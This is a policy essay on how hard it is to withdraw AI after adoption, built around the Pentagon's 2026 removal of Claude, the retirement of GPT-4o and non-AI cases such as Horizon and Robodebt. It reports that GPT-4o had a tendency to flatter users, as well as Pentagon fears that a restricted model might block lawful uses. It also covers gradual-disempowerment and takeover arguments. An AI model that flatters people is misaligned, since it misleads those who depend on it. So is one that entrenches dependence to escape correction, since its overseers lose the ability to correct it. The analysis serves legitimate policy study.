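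Withdrawing AI altogether is harder because it can take over judgements that staff used to make, such as whether a customer's account of a fire is plausible. Older software mostly took over calculations and record-keeping, and people went on making the decisions. People usually learn to judge such claims by handling many of them under someone who already can, so once AI handles the claims, fewer staff may be able to take the work back.

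Suppose a new claims handler needs three years of supervised work to become reliable, and an experienced handler can train two people at a time. An insurer that still has 40 experienced handlers can have 120 after three years. An insurer with only five can have 15 after three years, 45 after six and 135 after nine. It could try to hire experienced people from its competitors, but they may have let their handlers go too.

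A good AI tutor might prepare a new handler in less than three years. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, some of the programmers who asked the AI for explanations scored as well as those who worked without AI. But if the insurer is withdrawing its AI because of faulty judgement, it will not want the same AI to train the new handlers.

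## What happened when organisations tried to remove a system

In 2026, the US armed forces had to give up Anthropic's Claude, a language model that many of their staff liked and that ran inside some of their most important software. Officials said the Pentagon had stopped using it about seven months after ordering its removal. The military kept using AI, and most of Claude's work went to models from other developers.

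### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

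In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace these terms with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

The Pentagon argued that the law and the military should decide how to use a weapon or tool, not the company that sells it. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official said that the two banned categories had a large grey area, and that negotiating each use or having Claude unexpectedly block one would be unworkable. The official also said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, the defence software company that hosts Claude for the military, whether the US had used the model in the raid that captured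 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters.

The Pentagon also said it did not intend to carry out mass surveillance or take people out of targeting decisions (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). The dispute was therefore less about any planned use than about who should set the limits and how to define them.

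On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label the company a "supply chain risk", a category that normally covers firms linked to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused on February 26. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

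### The order to remove Claude

On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the same day and made it formal on March 3. On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That put the deadline at September 2.

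Ten defence start-ups with large contracts to lose stopped using Claude for military work within days and began replacing it, as Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported. All ten were backed by the same investment firm.

People inside the Pentagon were slower to give up Claude, according to a Reuters report that Air Force Times carried in March, based on interviews with staff, former officials and contractors. Some users delayed because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Another official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it, but called the change wasteful.

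In some cases, staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Programmers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and risked losing the agents they had built to sift data. One senior official sympathised but thought they should not have relied on a single tool.

Claude was hardest to remove from Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Maven's developers had built many of its prompts and workflows with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to connect another model and rebuild parts of the software. A source close to the company told Scientific American that changing the model was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). The slow parts were connecting to other software, getting security approvals and retraining staff.

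Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, also saw a risk in switching models. Experienced users had learned which of Claude's answers needed a second look, and they might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones.

### When Claude actually left

In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, a week after the deadline, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved. He said all of the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the remaining work would move by the end of the month, as Vincent reported.

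The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 213 days after the removal order and 33 days past the deadline. According to 정's account of the BBC report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), the removal ran late because Claude was in so many systems.

Several sources also told the BBC that the military had used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). They said it was used for work such as sorting satellite and drone images and helping to identify possible targets. That sounds like Maven, and if it was, Michael was wrong to say that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. But the military has other intelligence systems, and the sources may have been describing part of the 10% that he said was left.

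Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said on CBS that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Both men had reasons to call the move a success. In March, a contractor who preferred Claude had complained to Reuters that an earlier version of Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

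Even with the delay, the removal took seven months, less than the 12 to 18 months that Joe Saunders told Reuters it could take to certify a replacement for an existing system. Saunders runs a security company and had helped the military adopt chatbots. One likely reason for the speed is that the Pentagon already used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok for unclassified work, and xAI had agreed to terms for classified work before the ban. OpenAI announced its own classified deal within hours of the ban. Hegseth's new board could also waive any non-statutory rules that stood in the way. Officials have said much less about how they tested Claude's replacements than about when Claude was removed, so they may have saved some of the time by doing fewer of the checks Saunders expected.

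Seven months is also a long time to keep using a system if it is dangerous. The Pentagon called Claude a risk to national security in March and, according to the BBC, was still using it in a war in October.

### Two courts, opposite rulings

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so the company challenged it in two courts.

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the label and the president's order to all agencies, Fortune (2026) reported. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it no longer argued that Anthropic could access the Pentagon's systems and tamper with Claude.

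In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued because it did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted that overly restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court's record since 2018 suggests its full bench will probably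 rehear the case.

Neither ruling decided whether the Pentagon would stop using Claude. MeriTalk noted that Lin left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means. Most of the work had moved before the appeal court ruled. Civil agencies can still buy Claude.

### Why this was not a withdrawal of AI

The Pentagon replaced a vendor, but its use of AI did not shrink during the removal, and GenAI.mil kept gaining users over the summer. The return to Excel came closest to a withdrawal from AI, and staff disliked it.

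The case is good evidence that an organisation can replace a model it depends on when its leader insists and accepts the drawbacks. In February, a senior official had admitted to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other developers were behind in specialised government uses. Hegseth went ahead anyway, in wartime and against the wishes of many users.

But he was not giving up anything he wanted AI to do. The new suppliers accepted the "all lawful uses" standard, although OpenAI says its contract still rules out mass domestic surveillance and some uses in autonomous weapons. If all advanced models shared a fault, the military would have to use Excel for far more than a few searches to avoid it, and accept that a rival might keep using the models.

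### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

A developer can also remove a model from everyone at once. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the default model. Many users protested that the new model was colder or that it disrupted workflows they had built around the old one. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman admitted that it had been a mistake to remove models so suddenly when people depended on them.

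OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. That could still be several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

The main difference was probably the six months in between, during which OpenAI adjusted the newer models' personality and most users switched on their own. The protest that made OpenAI reverse its decision in August came mostly from individuals with little money at stake, because businesses that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface had not lost access.

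GPT-4o also had a known fault, a tendency to flatter people. In April 2025, an update made this much worse, and OpenAI restored the previous version within days. Few users objected. By August, many people were attached to GPT-4o's warmth, which is hard to separate from its flattery. If a model's fault is part of what users like about it, evidence of the fault may do little to make them give up the model.

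### Horizon and Robodebt

Two older government systems show how much depends on what else needs a system to run. Neither used modern AI.

In 1999, the UK Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Most branches belong to self-employed sub-postmasters. Their contracts made them repay missing money, and Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other authorities prosecuted more than 900 sub-postmasters. Some went to prison, and many more lost their savings or businesses.

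Outside investigators reported in 2013 that two bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, had affected 76 branches. In December 2019, the High Court found that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust". But the Post Office could not switch Horizon off without a replacement, because every branch used it to record sales, pay out money and balance its accounts. A plan to replace it with a system from IBM collapsed in 2016. The Post Office then tried to build its own and leave Horizon by 2025, but the estimated cost rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion, and it decided to buy an existing product instead. Branches were still using Horizon at the end of 2025.

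The Post Office kept Horizon because it depended on it, but that does not excuse the prosecutions. It could have kept the software and stopped treating its figures as proof of theft. Investigating each disputed shortfall would have cost money, but no branch would have closed. The court also found the version in use since 2017 far more robust than the original, so repairs had removed some of the reason to replace it. An adopter that can't do without an AI system may still be able to stop it from deciding cases where a mistake would ruin someone.

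Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover welfare overpayments. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had told the welfare agency. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. The averaging would show an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which the student earned nothing, and the agency would demand repayment unless the student could prove otherwise.

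The Australian government expanded its Robodebt welfare debt scheme in 2016 and stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, days before a federal court declared one such debt unlawful. The welfare agency could stop almost overnight because it paid benefits through other systems and could still recover a debt when it had evidence of what someone had earned. In 2020, the government agreed to repay about A$720 million to some 370,000 people.

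Robodebt was easy to stop, yet it ran for more than three years at full scale. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that income averaging might not be lawful, and newspapers were reporting many complaints by early 2017. Little software depended on the scheme, so removal was quick once ministers decided on it. But the government's budget depended on the large savings they had promised, and the ease of removal didn't make them decide sooner.

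### Replacing Huawei equipment

The US programme to remove Huawei equipment shows how much replacing a vendor can cost when the product is physical. Many small rural phone companies had bought equipment from Huawei, a Chinese firm, because it was cheap. Congress feared that China could use equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, to spy on or disrupt American networks, so in March 2020 it passed a law to pay the phone companies to remove it.

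In 2020, companies estimated the total cost at about $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion. When the companies applied for the money, they asked for $5.6 billion. The Federal Communications Commission, which runs the programme, accepted $4.98 billion of this but could pay only about 40 cents of each dollar it accepted. Congress did not cover the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024.

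Each company was supposed to finish within a year of its first payment. The commission granted many extensions, and some companies were still removing equipment in 2025, five years after the law passed. Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung offered good alternatives throughout. The delay came from shortages of money, supplies and crews to work on remote towers, while customers still needed a phone signal.

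Removing an AI model doesn't require work on towers, so the Pentagon's seven months are probably a better guide to how long it would take. The funding problem could easily recur, though. If a government ordered thousands of small hospitals to replace an AI system and underestimated the cost by the same factor of about 2.7, many would have to keep the banned system running until more money arrived.

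### Companies that gave work back to people

Since 2025, a few companies have returned work from AI to people, mostly in customer service. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 human agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. But it kept the assistant, and by late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 800 agents.

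In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, the bank apologised and admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs. It let the workers keep them but continued to invest in AI.

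The bank could correct its mistake in about a month because most of the affected staff were still there and still knew the work. If it had found out two years later, it would have had to recruit and train new staff. The union also mattered because it had evidence that the bot was falling short and a reason to publicise it.

In June 2024, McDonald's told its franchisees that it would end a test in which an IBM system took orders at more than 100 American drive-throughs, after customers had posted videos of the system's mistakes. Employees were taking the orders again by the end of July. The system was easy to remove because the test covered fewer than 1% of the company's US restaurants, and staff at all the others had never stopped taking orders. McDonald's said that it still expected to use voice ordering in future.

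These companies went back to human workers while they still had people who could do the job, so none of them had to rebuild a workforce. Customers had also noticed the systems' faults quickly.

| Case | Reason for removal | Substitute available | Planned time | Actual time | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | Dispute over limits on use | Yes, models from several developers | 180 days | About seven months | Other companies' AI doing the same kinds of work |
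| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Move to newer models | Yes, but some users rejected it | Immediate | About six months, after a reversal | Newer OpenAI models |
| Horizon | False shortfalls and ageing software | None ready | By 2025 | Still in use at the end of 2025 | The whole system, with repairs |
| Robodebt | Unlawful method of calculating debts | Yes, evidence of actual earnings | No plan until 2019 | Almost immediate, after more than three years of full use | Benefit payments and other debt recovery |
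| Huawei equipment in the US | Fear of spying and disruption | Yes, equipment from other makers | One year from each company's first payment | Unfinished in 2025 for some companies | The same networks with other equipment |
| Klarna's customer service | Poor quality | Yes, human agents | None announced | Partial return from May 2025 | The AI assistant, with more work than before |
| Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs | Bank misjudged its need for staff | Yes, the existing staff | None | About one month | Continued investment in AI |
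| McDonald's drive-through test | End of a test with visible errors | Yes, the existing staff | About six weeks | About six weeks | Human order-taking, with plans to try AI again |

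## Who would resist withdrawal once an economy depends on AI

Secretary Hegseth could order the Pentagon to replace Claude because he controlled the department and because other suppliers were ready. Nobody has that authority over a whole economy. Withdrawing AI everywhere at once would also hurt each organisation more than if it withdrew alone.

Suppose a country has 100 insurers, each of which would need 100 experienced claims handlers to work without AI, and only 500 such handlers remain. One insurer can hire its 100 within months if it pays enough. If all the insurers' models shared a fault and they had to stop using AI at the same time, they would need 10,000. At the training rate in the earlier example of a single insurer, reaching that number would take nine years. Meanwhile, unpaid claims would pile up, and the garages and builders who rely on insurance payments would suffer too.

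Only a government could order AI withdrawn from an economy that depends on it. The government would have to want to do this and overcome opposition from everyone who stood to lose.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that governments would want to. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
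2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The rest comes from the fact that these institutions can't run without people's work and thought.
3. AI that does the work weakens both kinds of influence. For example, a strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software.
4. Some institutions already profit from harming people, and AI would help them do it more effectively.
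5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it.
6. If this goes far enough, people lose control of the resources they need to live and can't get it back.

This can happen even if no AI system seeks power, as long as companies, officials and consumers keep choosing AI because it serves them better in the short run.

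The argument about states is the most relevant to withdrawal. States need their citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and obey most laws without being forced to. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which gets its income from oil or similar sources and has less need to listen to its citizens.

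Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A policy that halved wages would cut its total revenue by 40%, so the government would have a strong reason to avoid it. If AI companies paid 80% of the taxes instead and wages provided the other 20%, the same policy would cut revenue by only 10%, while withdrawing AI would threaten most of the budget.

Taxing AI and sharing the money is an obvious remedy, but it would make withdrawal harder, because people who live on the payments would lose their income if the AI were withdrawn. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would also make people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them.

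The comparison with oil doesn't prove that any of this will happen. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy, though it was already one when it found the oil and still taxes wages heavily. A country that already has strong courts and elections when it adopts AI might keep them too.

### The critics and the replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique posted online, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that people would still own the companies, land and machines. AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax AI earnings. If most people lost their influence, it would pass to a few owners and officials rather than to machines. The critique considers this concentration of power, or a disaster caused by misaligned AI, about ten times as likely as a future in which everyone loses power to well-aligned AI.

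Defenders of the original paper replied in the comments that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may not be able to. They also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in some of the leading developers.

If a few owners held most of the wealth that AI produced, they would have the most to lose if AI were withdrawn and the most money to spend on preventing that.

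The critique also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people will understand it better once it has begun and AI can help them solve it. It adds that the leaders of a few countries and companies could get honest advice from their AI systems and agree to stop. One defender replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that kept them rich for a hundred years and gave AI control afterwards. Another compared them to British kings, who kept their titles while others took over their powers. A third commenter objected that the kings lost those powers through rebellion and the threat of execution, so the change did not go unnoticed.

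The argument about time depends on how fast the cost of acting rises. In the earlier example, withdrawing the AI would have cost the insurer 4 soon after it built its agents, but 30 once everyone had forgotten the manual procedure. If that pattern holds across an economy, people may fully understand the problem and still find it too expensive to fix.

People will also keep the right to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, predicts that they will use their votes to regulate AI and to support those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections may continue, but expect them to matter less if politicians rely on AI to write and interpret laws.

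Personal AI representatives could help citizens keep up. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* recommends them but explains why they wouldn't be enough. A citizen with a cheap model would face a corporation with the best one available. The corporation's AI systems would also work towards a single goal, while millions of citizens' representatives would have to reconcile different goals.

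Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the different criticism that Kulveit and colleagues leave out people who fight back. In their account every feedback makes the problem worse, but new technology has often provoked organised resistance, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on AI, opposed by people who have lost work or independence because of it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to make it harder, and neither paper can show how such a conflict would end.

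### Stopping new models and removing old ones

A government worried about AI could withdraw some of it and keep the rest. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder. It rates societal dependence on AI, together with public support for it, as "difficult" to reverse. It rates the influence of AI companies as "reversible" and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to undo. According to the paper, dependence and company influence also reinforce each other.

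These ratings are the judgements of one researcher, Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. The paper's plan is milder than withdrawal. Governments would ban training above a certain amount of computing power and monitor large groups of AI chips, while adopters kept using existing models. The table shows how much this milder plan could reduce opposition.

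| Who might object | What they lose if developers stop training stronger models | What they lose if adopters also give up existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Future improvements | Tools they use every day and, for some, an AI companion |
| Employers | Future savings | Present savings, plus the cost of rebuilding their staff and software |
| Investors | Profits they expected from further progress | Most of the profits from present sales too |
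| Developers | Their main way to get ahead of rivals | Most of their business |
| Governments | Some expected growth, and possibly a military lead | Tax revenue and public services that run on AI |

Employers and users would have much less reason to resist a halt on new models than a withdrawal of existing ones. Investors and developers would still have a lot to lose from a halt, because they have paid for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

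The compromise works only if the existing models are safe enough to keep. If a dangerous model were already in use, Barnett's plan would require governments to monitor everyone capable of running it. Copies are easy to make, and no one has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted them all. Barnett also warns that governments may not recognise their last chance to act until it has passed, which is another problem with waiting to respond until trouble emerges.

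A halt on training new models could speed up deployment of existing ones. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, suggests that companies might compete harder to sell the models they had, to win customers before the halt ended. Adopters would then become more dependent on AI during the halt, even though it was meant to make them safer.

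### Lenders with something to lose

In November 2026, the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) about the borrowing behind the AI boom. It estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The total would be higher if it included the debts of chip makers and data-centre operators. The Bank said the boom was supporting global growth but making the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks.

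A decision to restrict AI would be one such setback. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre with $8 billion of borrowed money. If a ban on new models cut the data centre's value to $7 billion, the owners would lose their $2 billion and the lenders could lose $1 billion. The lenders may include pension funds, so a retired teacher who has never used AI could have a reason to oppose the ban. A finance minister might also oppose it for fear of a banking crisis.

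Debt can also weaken investors' support for AI. If the expected profits don't appear, investors may stop paying for new data centres without a government ordering them to. Having already taken their losses, they would have less reason to resist withdrawal. But a crash wouldn't necessarily make anyone give up AI. People kept using the internet after technology shares collapsed in 2000, and bankrupt companies' cables kept carrying data under new owners.

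### Why a minority can block a worthwhile withdrawal

Those who would lose money from a withdrawal are often easier to organise than those who would benefit. Suppose a faulty AI system costs 50 million customers $40 a year each, or $2 billion, and removing it would cost ten companies $150 million a year each, or $1.5 billion. Removal would leave society $500 million a year better off, but few customers would spend even a day campaigning to save $40 a year. Each company could spend tens of millions of dollars lobbying against removal and still save money if the lobbying succeeded.

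AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour light regulation. Barnett expects developers to lobby against restraint in the same way, and perhaps to use their own AI systems to sway public opinion. The paper cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics of the industry.

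The industry isn't united, however. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A developer can want rules that also bind its rivals, as the race models predict, but may still oppose the removal of its own products. Neither group was campaigning for adopters to withdraw AI.

### Whether fast adoption can divide the opposition

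A company might also weaken its opponents by making them depend on its product before they unite. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) presents the closest formal model. In it, one side wants to restrict AI to uses that help workers rather than replace them, and the other wants no such limits. The two sides fight a series of battles, and a side that has split into parts is weaker in each one.

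Suppose the opponents of restrictions are united and twice as strong as the supporters. The supporters then have a 33% chance of winning if they unite, 24% if they split in two and 17% if they split in three. Uniting takes resources, such as the time and money that a profession not yet threatened by AI must spend on helping one that is. For a movement split in two, uniting raises the chance of victory by about 9.5 percentage points, so a group should join only if it values victory at more than 10.5 times what it gives up to unite.

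Park and Tegmark use the model to explain why people wait. In 2022, some digital artists thought the threat from AI images was exaggerated, and the images improved greatly within a year. The model doesn't include dependence on AI, but it is easy to add. Suppose victory is worth 15 to a group of accountants, which is enough for them to join. If they build their work around AI and would lose 7 from restrictions, victory is worth only 8 and they stay out. If they would lose more than 15, they would rather the movement lost. In the model, uniting requires everyone's consent, so one dependent group can keep the movement divided.

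Uber has shown that a company can turn its customers into political allies. When New York's mayor proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing services in 2015, Uber used its app to rally passengers against the plan, and the city dropped it. But in 2018, with streets more crowded and drivers earning less, the city stopped issuing most new licences. Cars already licensed could keep working, so passengers kept the service they relied on. Uber had grown during the delay, but the city was still able to regulate it.

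There is little evidence that AI developers spread their products quickly to prevent opposition. Park and Tegmark collected statements by industry leaders that might discourage people from resisting, such as claims that AI is inevitable, and said that these don't prove an intention to divide anyone. The $1 deals for US agencies show that sellers and officials wanted the agencies to keep using the products, but most introductory offers have that aim. At first, a company that wants only customers would behave much like one that also wants political protection. Internal documents could reveal which motive a company had, but the effect on later opposition would be similar either way.

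### Distrust, lost jobs and lawsuits

Public opinion is the most obvious counterweight to all this money. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. The essay on 2030 describes dislike of AI as a rare issue that unites American voters of both parties, and predicts that governments will act if AI causes widespread economic pain.

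But people often keep using things they distrust. More than half of US employees use AI at work at least occasionally, and some of them must be worried about it. A voter may support stricter rules on AI in general and still object to losing the system that answers their medical questions at night.

Job losses should produce more determined opponents of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may organise better than earlier victims of automation. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in their 2023 strike, while studios still needed them to write. Workers have less power once an employer has learned to do without them, though they can still vote. Recently dismissed workers also make withdrawal easier because they could return to their old jobs, but only until they retire, find other work or lose their skills.

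Resistance to AI might therefore achieve the most before the economy depends on it. Jedlička argues that fear of advanced AI could change politics before the technology arrives, and calls such a break a "social singularity". It could lead governments to restrict AI while most organisations can still manage without it. But if the feared harm then failed to appear, the warnings would lose credibility, as they do in Bostrom's story.

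Lawsuits have so far changed how companies build and sell AI more than whether people use it. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. It had to destroy the pirated files but could keep selling its models. That same year, after lawsuits over harm to minors, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its AI companions. This withdrew a service from one group of users, but it was not a service that hospitals or banks depended on.

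### Whether an accident would bring withdrawal or repairs

Tan's model predicts that a serious accident would do little to slow rival developers, but it leaves out voters and regulators. Past accidents with other technologies show that voters and regulators can force the withdrawal of even an important technology.

Before the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, nuclear power supplied about a quarter of Japan's electricity. By September 2013, Japan had no reactors running, and it didn't restart one until August 2015. It could do this because it had other power stations and could import more fuel for them, at great expense. Germany had suffered no accident of its own, but in 2011 it responded to Fukushima by deciding to close all its reactors permanently, and it shut the last in 2023.

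Self-driving cars are a closer case to AI. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because, according to the state, the company had withheld information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Its rival Waymo kept operating and expanded, so self-driving cars stayed in use even though the accident took one company's cars off the road, much as the Pentagon kept using AI after it removed Claude.

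When a system is part of daily operations, customers may accept repairs rather than stop using it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike corrected the update the same day and later reported that it had retained about 97% of its subscription business. Its customers still needed protection from hackers, and the fault had a clear cause that engineers could fix.

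An AI accident would probably lead to repairs if investigators could blame one update or one company. Withdrawal would be more likely if many people died, nobody could explain the failure, and adopters had another way to do the work. Mass deaths and an unexplained failure would make people want to remove AI, but they might be unable to without an alternative. A company could also train a model to avoid one visible error and call the failure repaired, even if the cause remained.

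Governments might restrict the wrong uses, too. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes a fictional terrorist attack carried out with the help of AI, after which the US government bars new models from general release. Developers still use them for research and the armed forces use them for national security, while China begins its own secret programme. The author favours wide release and has ties to a company that sells AI, but the worry is plausible. A government can more easily take a model away from the public than give up one it thinks it needs against an enemy, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice if that model began to fail.

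## Measures that ease the pressure or keep withdrawal possible

Governments can act before an accident happens. They can reduce what developers gain by hurrying, and they can require adopters to examine a system before relying on it and to stay able to work without it. Every such measure has drawbacks, and some leave the incentive to hurry in place. For example, an audit may find a fault without making the developer any less afraid of coming second.

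### Liability, audits and speed limits compared

Gan's model of three racing developers allows a rough comparison of these measures, although its figures start from an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Measure | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Audits that raise safety spending from 5% to 25% of computing power | 75% | 54% |
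| Liability that makes each developer count all the danger its own research adds for the group, rather than a third of it | 3% | 33% |
| A common limit on pace | 0.06% | 6% |

The liability row shows Gan's case in which developers take full account of the danger they create for one another. He doesn't model a liability law directly, but this is the most such a law could achieve among developers. They slow down a great deal, but less than under a common limit, because finishing early still improves a developer's chance of winning the market.

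A real law would probably achieve less. By Tan's calculation, the payment would have to be at least as large as the developer's own loss in a catastrophe, which no company could afford. Nuclear power is a partial precedent. US law requires a nuclear plant's owner to carry $500 million of insurance, and all the owners together cover damage up to about $16 billion. But Congress capped their liability in 1957 because companies were unwilling to build plants without a cap, so a government that wants a technology badly enough may weaken liability to get it. It is also hard to tell how much the insurance has improved safety, since regulators inspect the plants as well. The European Commission dropped its proposal for an AI liability law in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

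### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in December.

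| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the voluntary commitments as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors have no deadline, and the companies face no penalties and don't have to publish the results.

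The order of the deadlines is also odd, since each company must hire an auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar problem in OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, where the audits depend on earlier steps that OpenAI didn't spell out.

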